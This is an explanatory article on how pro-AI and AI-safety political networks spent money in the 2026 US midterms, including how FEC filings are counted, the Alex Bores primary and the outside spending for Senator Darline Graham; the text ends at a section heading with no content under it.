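# Pro-AI super PAC spending by party in the 2026 US midterms, and the $4.5 million for Senator Darline Graham

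## What the figures count: super PACs, independent expenditures and filing dates

On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Newsweek published *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), which used federal filings to count what pro-AI political groups had spent on candidates for Congress. It put the total at over $29 million, with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The most spent on any candidate was $4.5 million, for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

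Darline Graham, a Republican, took the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. Outside groups spent the $4.5 million to help her, under rules that bar them from giving her any of it. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews on 3 November in a major upset, according to CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026).

The pro-AI groups, which Newsweek calls AI boosters, want light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook. Their main aim in Congress is preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. Their largest network is Leading the Future, which has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. Citation Needed, which keeps a public record of such spending, says American Mission works to head off stricter regulation, chiefly by pushing for federal rules that would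 override stronger state ones. The opposing Public First network backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. Newsweek calls this camp AI skeptics, though Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, gave the network $20 million, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). AI companies and their investors are therefore funding both sides. The two sides disagree about how strict the rules should be and which level of government should write them. These are separate questions, because a preemption law with weak federal standards would wipe out strict state laws, while one with strong standards might not weaken protection at all.

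### What a super PAC may and may not do

Most of the spending covered here came from super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees and spend them on federal elections. They may not give candidates cash or gifts in kind, or coordinate advertising with a campaign, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that receives and publishes campaign finance reports. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. A related case, *SpeechNow*, and FEC decisions then led to the creation of super PACs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

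A direct contribution, by contrast, goes to the candidate's own campaign, which decides how to use it, and the law caps the amount. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. A multicandidate PAC, an established PAC that gives to several campaigns, may give $5,000. To raise $4.5 million in direct contributions from individuals for one election, a campaign would need almost 1,300 people to give the maximum.

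In early October, Citation Needed listed $2.1 million in PAC spending on the South Carolina Senate race, compared with $55,000 in direct contributions. Lindsey Graham received $51,500 of the direct contributions from Palantir, Microsoft, Anduril and one other company, or their executives. The $2.1 million also includes money that American Mission spent supporting him, so it is not the total spent for his sister.

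When a news report says a candidate "received" millions from a super PAC, it means that the super PAC bought advertising to help elect her. Her campaign could not spend the money on staff or travel, and could not lawfully help plan the advertisements. People disagree about how independent such spending really is. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a campaign finance watchdog, calls for stronger and better-enforced rules to keep it separate from candidates and parties.

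### One independent expenditure, step by step

The legal term for this spending is "independent expenditure." The FEC's *Independent expenditures file description* defines it as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, without the cooperation of the candidate, the campaign or a party.

American Mission's June 2026 spending in support of Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma congressman running for the Senate, shows how a purchase enters the record. The group incurred two costs with one vendor, Summit Ridge Media Group of Reno, Nevada: $101,980.44 on 5 June for media placement and text messages, and $118,636.11 on 8 June for placement and production. The material went out to the public on 9 June.

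Under the FEC's *48-hour reports* rules, a committee whose independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000 must notify the agency within 48 hours of public distribution, regardless of when it pays. The FEC received American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) on the evening of 10 June.

On the form, known as Schedule E, the committee enters the vendor, amount, purpose and dates. It names the candidate, office and state, and ticks a box marked "Support" or "Oppose". It also gives its total spending so far that year for the same race and election, here $220,616.55. An officer then certifies, under penalty of perjury, that no candidate or party was involved in the spending. American Mission also reported $330,084.69 in the same filing for Barry Moore, a Republican in a Senate runoff in Alabama. The spending on Moore has its own running total because committees add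 up their spending separately for each race and election.

The vendor's name may not show how a super PAC's money was spent. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced an FEC complaint accusing American Mission and Think Big of paying through shell companies to conceal how they spend their money.

The FEC's data file records the tick as a letter, S for support or O for oppose. The letter applies to the candidate named in the advertisement, who is not always the one it is meant to help. If a group had attacked Andrews to help Graham, the file would show an O beside a Democrat's name and nothing beside Graham's. Adding up spending "on Democrats" without checking the letter therefore mixes support with attacks. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, whose figures run to 22 June 2026 and include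 AI groups on both sides, lists $21.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.6 million opposing them, so spending "on Democrats" could mean either $21.6 million or $30.2 million. Support for Republicans was $16.8 million.

### How the same dollar gets counted twice

After reporting the Hern money in the rapid notice, the committee must report it again, on another Schedule E, in its next regular report. For a committee that files quarterly, that report covered April to June and was due on 15 July.

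Both filings describe the same purchase of $220,616.55. Adding the notices to the regular reports counts it twice and gives $441,233.10 for Hern. Deleting exact matches does not always remove the double counting, because a single advertisement can appear under two different amounts. Under the FEC's *Estimating independent expenditures* guidance, a committee that does not yet know the cost of an advertisement puts an estimate in the notice and the actual cost in the regular report.

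When a committee amends a notice, the FEC's bulk file keeps both versions, and the agency warns that totals will be too high unless the user removes the duplicates. In March 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's Democratic arm, withdrew $1 million it had reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois by amending every item to zero. A count that kept the original version would still include the $1 million. The FEC's *Version methodology* marks notices as current or past, but some filers do not make clear whether a filing is new or an amendment. The FEC labels those filings "unknown" and lets the user decide how to treat them.

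There are two sound ways to count the spending. The first uses only the latest versions of the rapid notices, which is quick but misses spending below the reporting thresholds. The second uses the regular reports up to their closing date and adds only the notices for advertising distributed after that date. According to *About This Tracker*, the guide to a database run by the AI politics publication Transformer, an automatic process collects new filings every six hours and replaces earlier versions with amended ones.

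### The 2026 filing calendar

Much of the confusion over the Graham money comes from the gap between a report's closing date and its filing deadline, which can be weeks apart. The table combines the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* schedule with its *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* for the general election.

| Filing | What it covers | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| October quarterly, or Q3 report | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October |
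| Pre-general report | 1 to 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general report | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December |
| Year-end report | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |
| 48-hour report | Independent expenditures of $10,000 or more in a race, up to 14 October | Within 48 hours of distribution |
| 24-hour report | Independent expenditures of $1,000 or more in a race, 15 October to 1 November | Within 24 hours of distribution |

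Quarterly filers must file a pre-general report only if they gave or spent money on the general election between 1 and 14 October. If they did not, their post-general report covers the period from 1 October, according to the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*. Monthly filers follow the same dates around the general election.

Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures* rules, a committee adds what it spends for a candidate to what it spends against her opponent, so spending $6,000 on each triggers a 48-hour report. From 15 October the reporting threshold drops to $1,000, and the FEC's *24-hour reports* rules shorten the deadline to a day. This requirement ends just before the vote, so an advertisement first distributed on 2 or 3 November need not be reported until the post-general report, a month after the election.

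Rapid notices also leave out the donors. A voter in late October could learn within a day that a super PAC had bought advertising for Graham, but would have to wait until 3 December to learn who had given to that super PAC since mid-October.

Newsweek attributed Graham's $4.5 million to "Q3" filings. A Q3 report covers spending only up to 30 September, a month before the article appeared. That period includes the $56,451.63 for text messages and production naming Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, listed in American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 25 July. Some of the Graham money was apparently spent later. Building the Future is a super PAC that the people behind Leading the Future created in 2026 to support candidates who back data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the group had raised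 and spent nothing by 30 September, but had made $2.51 million in independent expenditures supporting Graham by 1 December. Q3 reports would include none of that $2.51 million, while 24- and 48-hour reports would have disclosed most or all of it within a day or two.

Totals for the wider network shift in the same way. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts Leading the Future's independent expenditures at $26.3 million as of 22 June. By 3 September they had passed $28 million, according to Sludge's *AI money floods state fights over data centers* (2026). Campaign Legal Center reported a much larger figure in late September, more than $180 million, but it counts the money AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides, whether or not those groups had spent it.

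### Money that no candidate total includes

Newsweek left out 501(c)(4) groups, which are nonprofits that may do some political work. They are often called "dark money" groups because they generally need not name their donors. The Leading the Future network has one, Build American AI. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), it had about $50 million at the end of August, more than Newsweek's entire count two months later. It planned to spend on advertising, research and local organizing in support of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

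A nonprofit that keeps its donors secret must still report its independent expenditures, meaning what it spends telling people to vote for or against a federal candidate. The FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* applies the same $10,000 threshold to groups that are not political committees, on a separate form. To decide whether an advertisement counts, the FEC asks whether a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The sponsor's intention is irrelevant. An advertisement that praises data centers for bringing jobs does not meet the test, even if it runs during a campaign in which data centers are the main issue. It is issue advertising, and its cost need not appear beside any candidate's name.

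Leading the Future used this route in May 2026, when it endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states. It supported them with "paid awareness campaigns" through Build American AI, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* could not list amounts for these. Newsweek's pool excludes state politicians anyway, but a nonprofit could run the same sort of campaign around a race for Congress. Rouhandeh thought the $29 million was probably only a small part of the total. He was guessing about spending that isn't public, but the guess is reasonable, since the Brennan Center estimates that groups that do not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 elections.

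## August 2025 to early July 2026: the AI networks and their spending in both parties' primaries

Leading the Future appeared soon after the AI industry failed to get Congress to stop states from making their own AI laws. The House had passed a ten-year ban in a budget bill earlier in 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, had both supported the idea. The Senate dropped the ban after members of both parties objected, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

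In late August a group of investors and executives announced a super PAC network with $100 million for the midterms. The network planned to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties in state and federal races, and to oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. Its named backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

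### Four donors and a model from crypto

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future itself has reported raising. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The Brockmans gave as individuals, although some trackers list their money under OpenAI.

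By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised a much larger sum, more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The affiliates include Build American AI, the nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so nobody can check that total against FEC filings.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to its two party arms. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $5 million each to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which works in Democratic races. In the second quarter it sent each another $10 million and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Each arm therefore received $15 million in the first half of the year, so any lean toward one party came from how the arms spent the money.

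The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want to regulate the industry, and spending freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake.

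Vlasto used to work for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. His co-leader, Zac Moffatt, ran digital operations for Republican Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads a conservative consulting firm. The network needs people from both parties because it wants Congress to override state AI rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so such a law would almost certainly require votes from both parties.

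Having two arms also lets the network send opposite messages to different voters, which a committee with one name and one set of advertisements could hardly do. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that an online Think Big advertisement told Utah voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA". American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Both arms drew on the same few donors.

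Leading the Future says it wants a "strong and smart" national framework for AI that creates jobs, beats China and protects children. This leaves open how strict the framework would be. Build American AI has been more specific, urging Congress to adopt the framework that the White House published in March 2026, according to Common Dreams. That plan would have Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard", The Texas Tribune reported.

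### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, started the Public First network later in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has three super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, for Republicans. The structure closely resembles that of Leading the Future, and both networks include a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

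Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a left-of-center technology trade group, says the contest began earlier. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic, which had been supporting state AI laws. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, and the two companies now compete for customers, staff and investors.

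On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. It listed four aims: requirements that AI companies disclose more about how they manage risks; a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards; export controls on AI chips; and rules targeting biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented Anthropic's first $20 million donation as support for candidates. But when Anthropic announced a second $20 million on 21 July, it said both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Its February announcement had mentioned public education but not this restriction.

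The limit matters because the nonprofit pays for much of the network's election spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by 30 September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. It could therefore obey Anthropic's condition and still put millions into campaigns. Because of the condition, it would be wrong to say that Anthropic bought a particular advertisement. But its gifts are still relevant to the network's election spending, because a company that pays for a group's educational work leaves the group more of its other donors' money for elections.

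Anthropic's staff gave directly to the super PACs, separately from the company. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million from staff, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 May and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, on 8 June. The company's condition does not cover these gifts.

Critics suggest that Anthropic is backing policies that would help its own business. Anthropic replies that its policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that disclosure rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That limit partly answers the common complaint that regulation backed by big companies burdens small competitors. It does less to address the advantage Anthropic could gain over large competitors. A company that already does what a law requires has less to change than a rival that doesn't,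 and export controls would hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. But good policy can also benefit the company that proposes it, so the commercial benefit is not evidence that the policies are bad.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own committees, which work mainly in state races, so almost none of their spending bears on the party split in Congress. Forge the Future supports Republicans, Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats, and the American Technology Excellence Project works with both parties against state AI bills. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* gives $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for the other two committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* gives $45 million for the project and $20 million for a Meta committee in California, also a total of $65 million, so Axios' two figures may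 overlap. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by 22 June, including more than $1.2 million in Texas state primaries.

### Spending by candidate

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate. Primaries draw fewer voters and effectively decide the seat in the many House districts that are safe for one party, so the same advertising budget may have more effect. The table gives some of the main sums. The Think Big figures come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which covers the period up to 1 December, but nearly all of the money listed went into the primaries.

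| Candidate | Race | Committee | Spent in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Kingston (R) | Georgia 1st District | American Mission | $960,428 |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st District | American Mission | $877,000 by 25 May |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th District | American Mission | $747,550 |
| Andy Barr (R) | Kentucky Senate | American Mission | $676,000 by 11 May |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd District | Think Big | $1.43 million |
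| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th District | Think Big | $1.14 million |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st District | Think Big | $1.13 million |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th District | Think Big | $1.12 million |
| Robert Menendez (D) | New Jersey 8th District | Think Big | $638,280 |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th District | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $1.62 million |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th District | Defending Our Values PAC | $1.5 million |

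Most early results were good for both networks. Gober won his primary in March. On 19 May Barr beat Daniel Cameron by 64% to 28% in Kentucky, and Kingston won in Georgia without a runoff, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. McAdams and Bean became their party's nominees. On the Public First side, Foushee won, and De La Cruz took his runoff on 26 May by 58% to 42%. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat for whom Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $400,000, won his runoff the same day.

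Jackson was the costly exception. Think Big spent more on him than on any other candidate it supported, and he lost.

These wins are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Gober and Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican for whom American Mission spent $511,025, both got more than half the vote in the first round. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that their races were never close. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising that supported Gober, but a group that picks strong candidates in safe districts will have a good record whether or not its advertising works. Torres and Menendez were sitting members of Congress, who rarely lose.

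Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the strategy was to "elect kindred spirits", people who already agreed with the network. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center pointed to another benefit, which does not depend on the advertising changing the result: candidates notice who spends money for them, and others may fear angering an industry that can spend so much.

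The candidates' own views on AI are less clearly divided than the networks. Torres, Menendez and Val Hoyle of Oregon had all said that AI needed regulation before Leading the Future endorsed them, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican supported by the Public First network, called for uniform national rules and praised President Trump's AI framework, positions that a Leading the Future candidate might also take. Both networks supported Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma. By 11 June Defending Our Values had spent $808,000 on him, in addition to the American Mission money described earlier. In a race like that, the networks may have been competing for the goodwill of a likely winner.

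The advertisements also gave voters little information about AI. The Gober advertisement mentioned technology investment in Texas only as a way to "defeat China". One for Steinmann promised that she would promote American innovation. Polls at the time showed that most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers near them, which gave both networks a reason to avoid the subject.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

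The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman and former Palantir employee. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress.

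Think Big began its attack in December with an advertisement that cost nearly $120,000. A second, for $326,000, claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, while at Palantir. His campaign sent Think Big a letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements", according to City & State (2026). The attack was an odd choice because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers, but it suited an audience of Manhattan Democrats, who were more likely to object to deportations than to an AI safety law.

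Another early advertisement did address AI, saying that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). This was the network's real complaint, since it wanted Congress to override such laws and a state legislator who had passed one was now running for Congress.

Public First joined in February, when Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $450,000 supporting Bores after Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Think Big reported $2.13 million of new spending in a single filing on 3 June. Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending rose from $3.95 million on 10 June to $10.8 million on 22 June, the day before the vote. The PAC bought television time, digital advertising, newspaper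 pages, billboards and a billboard truck.

Groups outside the two networks also helped him. Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor, launched the super PAC You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million for Bores. By around the start of June, Dream NYC had spent $581,549, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, reported $285,000 in spending in the last week.

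Bores was running against the power of technology companies, so this support gave his opponents something to attack. In a debate in early June, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, accused Bores of telling voters about the AI money spent against him but not that Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending to elect him, Fortune (2026) reported.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

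The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, and its spending may have contributed, but the winner, Lasher, held similar views. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers, but Leading the Future spent nothing opposing him.

It is uncertain whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly carried him to Congress. Calvin sides with Bores, but the attacks did make a little-known assemblyman nationally famous and drew in far more money for him than against him. Lasher, meanwhile, was the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's old boss.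 With so many other factors involved, the four-point gap cannot show what effect either network's advertising had.

The spending makes more sense as a warning to other candidates. Molly White, the independent researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the aim was to send a message. Kovacevich said Leading the Future wanted politicians to see what happened to people who regulated AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wanted them to see that it would defend such people. The race was a poor demonstration of either message, since Bores lost despite the money spent to support him, and the winner supported the same law without help from either network.

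### Why the totals for the Bores race differ

Published totals for the race run from $18.9 million to more than $29 million.

| Count | Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | 22 June | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | $18.9 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big, to the day before the vote |
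| Rogelberg | 26 June | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Think Big and several groups for Bores |
| WYSU | 14 July | Not given | Not given | Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| WYSU | 14 July | Not given | Not given | Over $29 million | AI and tech groups generally |
| Sledge | 29 October | Not given | Not given | $21.3 million | The two networks |
| Transformer | 1 December | $15.03 million | $8.16 million | $23.19 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big |

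Every count of the filings puts spending against Bores at between $8 million and $8.2 million. Almost all of the difference between the counts is in the money spent supporting him. Bores said his opponents spent over $10 million, which is more than the filings show.

The counts differ partly because the $18.9 million leaves out anything the committees reported on or after the day of the vote, and partly because they include different groups. Rogelberg's $19 million for Bores must cover more than the Public First network, because no count of Jobs and Democracy PAC goes above $15.03 million. Larsen's super PAC accounts for much of the rest. Rogelberg's headline therefore exaggerates by presenting the whole $27 million as a war between Anthropic and OpenAI.

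Differences in the dates and groups covered do not fully explain why the counts differ. Transformer and White both counted after the vote, but Transformer reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million for Bores, while White reports $13.2 million. The most likely cause is how they treat repeated or amended filings. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* includes six digital purchases of exactly $294,142 between 15 and 17 June. These could be equal installments, or the committee could have reported some of them more than once. White's total may be lower because her method removes more such entries than Transformer's. Given this uncertainty, the two networks' spending on the race is best stated as a range of $21 million to $23 million, including $8.2 million against Bores.

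### The party split in early July

The Bores race also distorts any count of AI money by party. In early July, Citation Needed's *Networks* listed $24.7 million in independent expenditures by the Leading the Future network and $20.8 million by the Public First network. CNBC counted a similar total, at least $44 million spent on 40 candidates by the end of June, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

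| Network | Supporting Republicans | Supporting Democrats | Opposing Democrats | Opposing Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $9.3 million (38%) | $7.2 million (29%) | $8 million (33%) | $0 |
| Public First | $4.7 million (23%) | $15.6 million (75%) | $0 | $98,000 (under 1%) |

Leading the Future spent $16.5 million supporting candidates of either party, of which $9.3 million, or 56%, supported Republicans. That $9.3 million was 38% of its total spending, which includes attacks. Spending for or against Democrats came to $15.2 million, or 62% of the total, and more than half of that went to attacks on them.

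The 56% figure is the better measure of which party the network helped. Money spent against Bores did not directly help Republicans, because he was running against other Democrats for a seat that a Democrat was going to win. That money belongs in a separate total, as a measure of how much the network wanted to stop him.

At this stage the network leaned only mildly toward Republicans, spending $2.1 million more to support them than to support Democrats. The gap arose because it backed more Republicans, not because it spent more on each. Common Dreams noted that, as of June, the three candidates who had benefited most from the network's money were all Democrats.

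The Public First network put 75% of its spending into supporting Democrats, but on White's figures $13.2 million of that $15.6 million was for Bores, who ran in a single Manhattan district. Excluding him, the network had spent almost twice as much supporting Republicans ($4.7 million) as Democrats (about $2.4 million). Its Democratic total shows that it would spend heavily to defend one author of an AI safety law, but is weak evidence that it prefers his party.

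By early July, the two networks together had spent $22.8 million supporting Democrats and $14 million supporting Republicans, though the pro-AI network alone slightly favored Republicans. Its Republican lean grew much stronger after the primaries. By White's later count, its support for Republicans had doubled to $18.8 million, compared with $10.6 million for Democrats.

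## July to October 2026: the money spent to elect Darline Graham

Before pro-AI money supported Darline Graham, a modest amount supported her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham. In June 2026 he beat five challengers to win the Republican nomination for a fifth term. Campaigns and outside groups spent $24.6 million on advertising in that primary, according to the *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis* by AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Of the $15.3 million in advertising that supported him, his own campaign paid for $13.3 million and the pro-AI group American Mission paid for $305,000, or 2%.

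Senator Lindsey Graham died of a ruptured aorta on 11 July. Governor Henry McMaster appointed Darline Graham to the seat for the rest of his term, which ends in January 2027. The appointment covered only that term, so Republicans had to choose a new nominee for the next six-year term in a special primary one month after his death. President Trump publicly urged her to run on 17 July, and ten candidates eventually filed, according to News from the States' *Here's what happened to the late Sen. Graham's leftover campaign dollars* (2026).

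Her main rivals were two sitting congressmen, Ralph Norman and Russell Fry. Former governor Mark Sanford also ran, as did Mark Lynch, a businessman who had lost to her brother in June. She and Norman advanced from the 11 August primary to a runoff on 25 August, which she won. She then had ten weeks to campaign against Annie Andrews, a pediatrician whom the Democrats had already nominated.

### A candidate without a record

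Darline Graham, whom some outlets call Darline Graham Nordone, had never run for office. She had worked at a state agency for blind residents. She took over much of her brother's campaign team, along with his Senate staff and his leadership PAC, a committee that politicians use to support their allies.

Most of the party's leaders in the state and in Washington backed her. Trump endorsed her and campaigned for her in South Carolina in the days before the runoff. McMaster endorsed her on 21 August. So did Tim Scott, the state's other senator, who chairs the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's fund for Senate races.

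Many Republican voters said they knew nothing about Graham or her positions, according to KLKN-TV's *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day*. Early in the campaign, she had drawn criticism for staying in Washington to vote in the Senate instead of meeting voters. *Follow the Money*, a piece favoring Norman in the newsletter senateconservatives, argued that voters could not check her qualifications because she had no record. Norman had served in the House for years and belonged to the hardline Freedom Caucus.

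In a telephone rally on the eve of the primary, Trump credited Graham with helping to make Todd Blanche attorney general and with getting a sanctions bill through the Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). She had been a senator for about a month, and Trump described the bill as one "that many have wanted for a long time", so other people had probably done much of the work.

*Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that Fry and Lynch were attacking Graham's support for data centers. Democrats made the same criticism their main attack in the fall. By the runoff, she also faced criticism for struggling with a basic national security question in a debate, according to Raw Story's *Darline Graham fumbles again over $500K donation from politically toxic group* (2026).

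Some of the division continued after the vote. On 31 August a reporter asked Norman what he would tell an undecided voter in November, and he answered, "Vote for Ralph Norman." His office said he had misheard the question and was not running as a write-in candidate.

### Who paid for her nomination

She had little time to raise money. By 5 August her campaign had raised $347,000, less than Norman's $935,000, including $400,000 of his own money. Fry had raised $495,000.

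Her brother's campaign, which had $2.3 million left at the end of June, helped her by sending money to the party. It could legally give another candidate only $2,000 per election, and it gave his sister $4,000, the combined maximum for the primary and runoff. But a campaign may transfer unlimited sums to a party committee, and a recent Supreme Court ruling lets party committees coordinate their spending with candidates. On 24 July his campaign sent $500,000 to the National Republican Senatorial Committee. By the end of the month, the committee had spent $165,000 in coordination with her campaign. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center called the race the "first major test" of the ruling.

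Super PACs spent far more. News from the States found in FEC filings that outside groups spent at least $5 million supporting Graham and at least $4.9 million attacking Norman over the primary and runoff. They spent $517,000 supporting Norman and $392,000 attacking Graham. In total, they spent at least $9.9 million on her side and about $900,000 on his.

Two super PACs that had previously worked almost entirely for her brother, Security is Strength and Palmetto Action, accounted for $3.4 million of the support and $4.8 million of the attacks. MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, reported spending $827,711.11 on text messages and phone calls on 24 August, the day before the runoff. This was its largest independent expenditure so far that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026). Invest in Tomorrow, a super PAC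 funded by the clean energy industry, announced a $1 million campaign against Norman because he had fought clean energy tax credits. Its statement did not mention Graham.

MAGA Inc. and her brother's two super PACs spent all but about $770,000 of the $5 million supporting Graham, and that remainder covers American Mission and every other group. The AI money therefore cannot have been the main reason she won the nomination. Norman blamed Trump's endorsement and outside money in general.

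American Mission also seems to have waited until after the first round. AdImpact did not name it among the groups advertising for her up to 10 August, and Citation Needed lists its support for her only under the runoff and the general election. By then she had Trump's endorsement and had reached the runoff.

At a campaign event on 19 August, a man asked Graham why she had taken $500,000 from a PAC aligned with data centers. She replied that she had "no control" over the money a PAC received or how it used that money. Raw Story called the money a donation that her campaign could have refused. That is almost certainly wrong, because the sum was a hundred times the $5,000 that a PAC may give a candidate. It must have been independent spending, most likely by American Mission, so she had no donation to refuse or return. She could have said publicly that she did not want the help, but when the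 man pressed her, she moved on to another questioner.

### A dated record of the pro-AI spending

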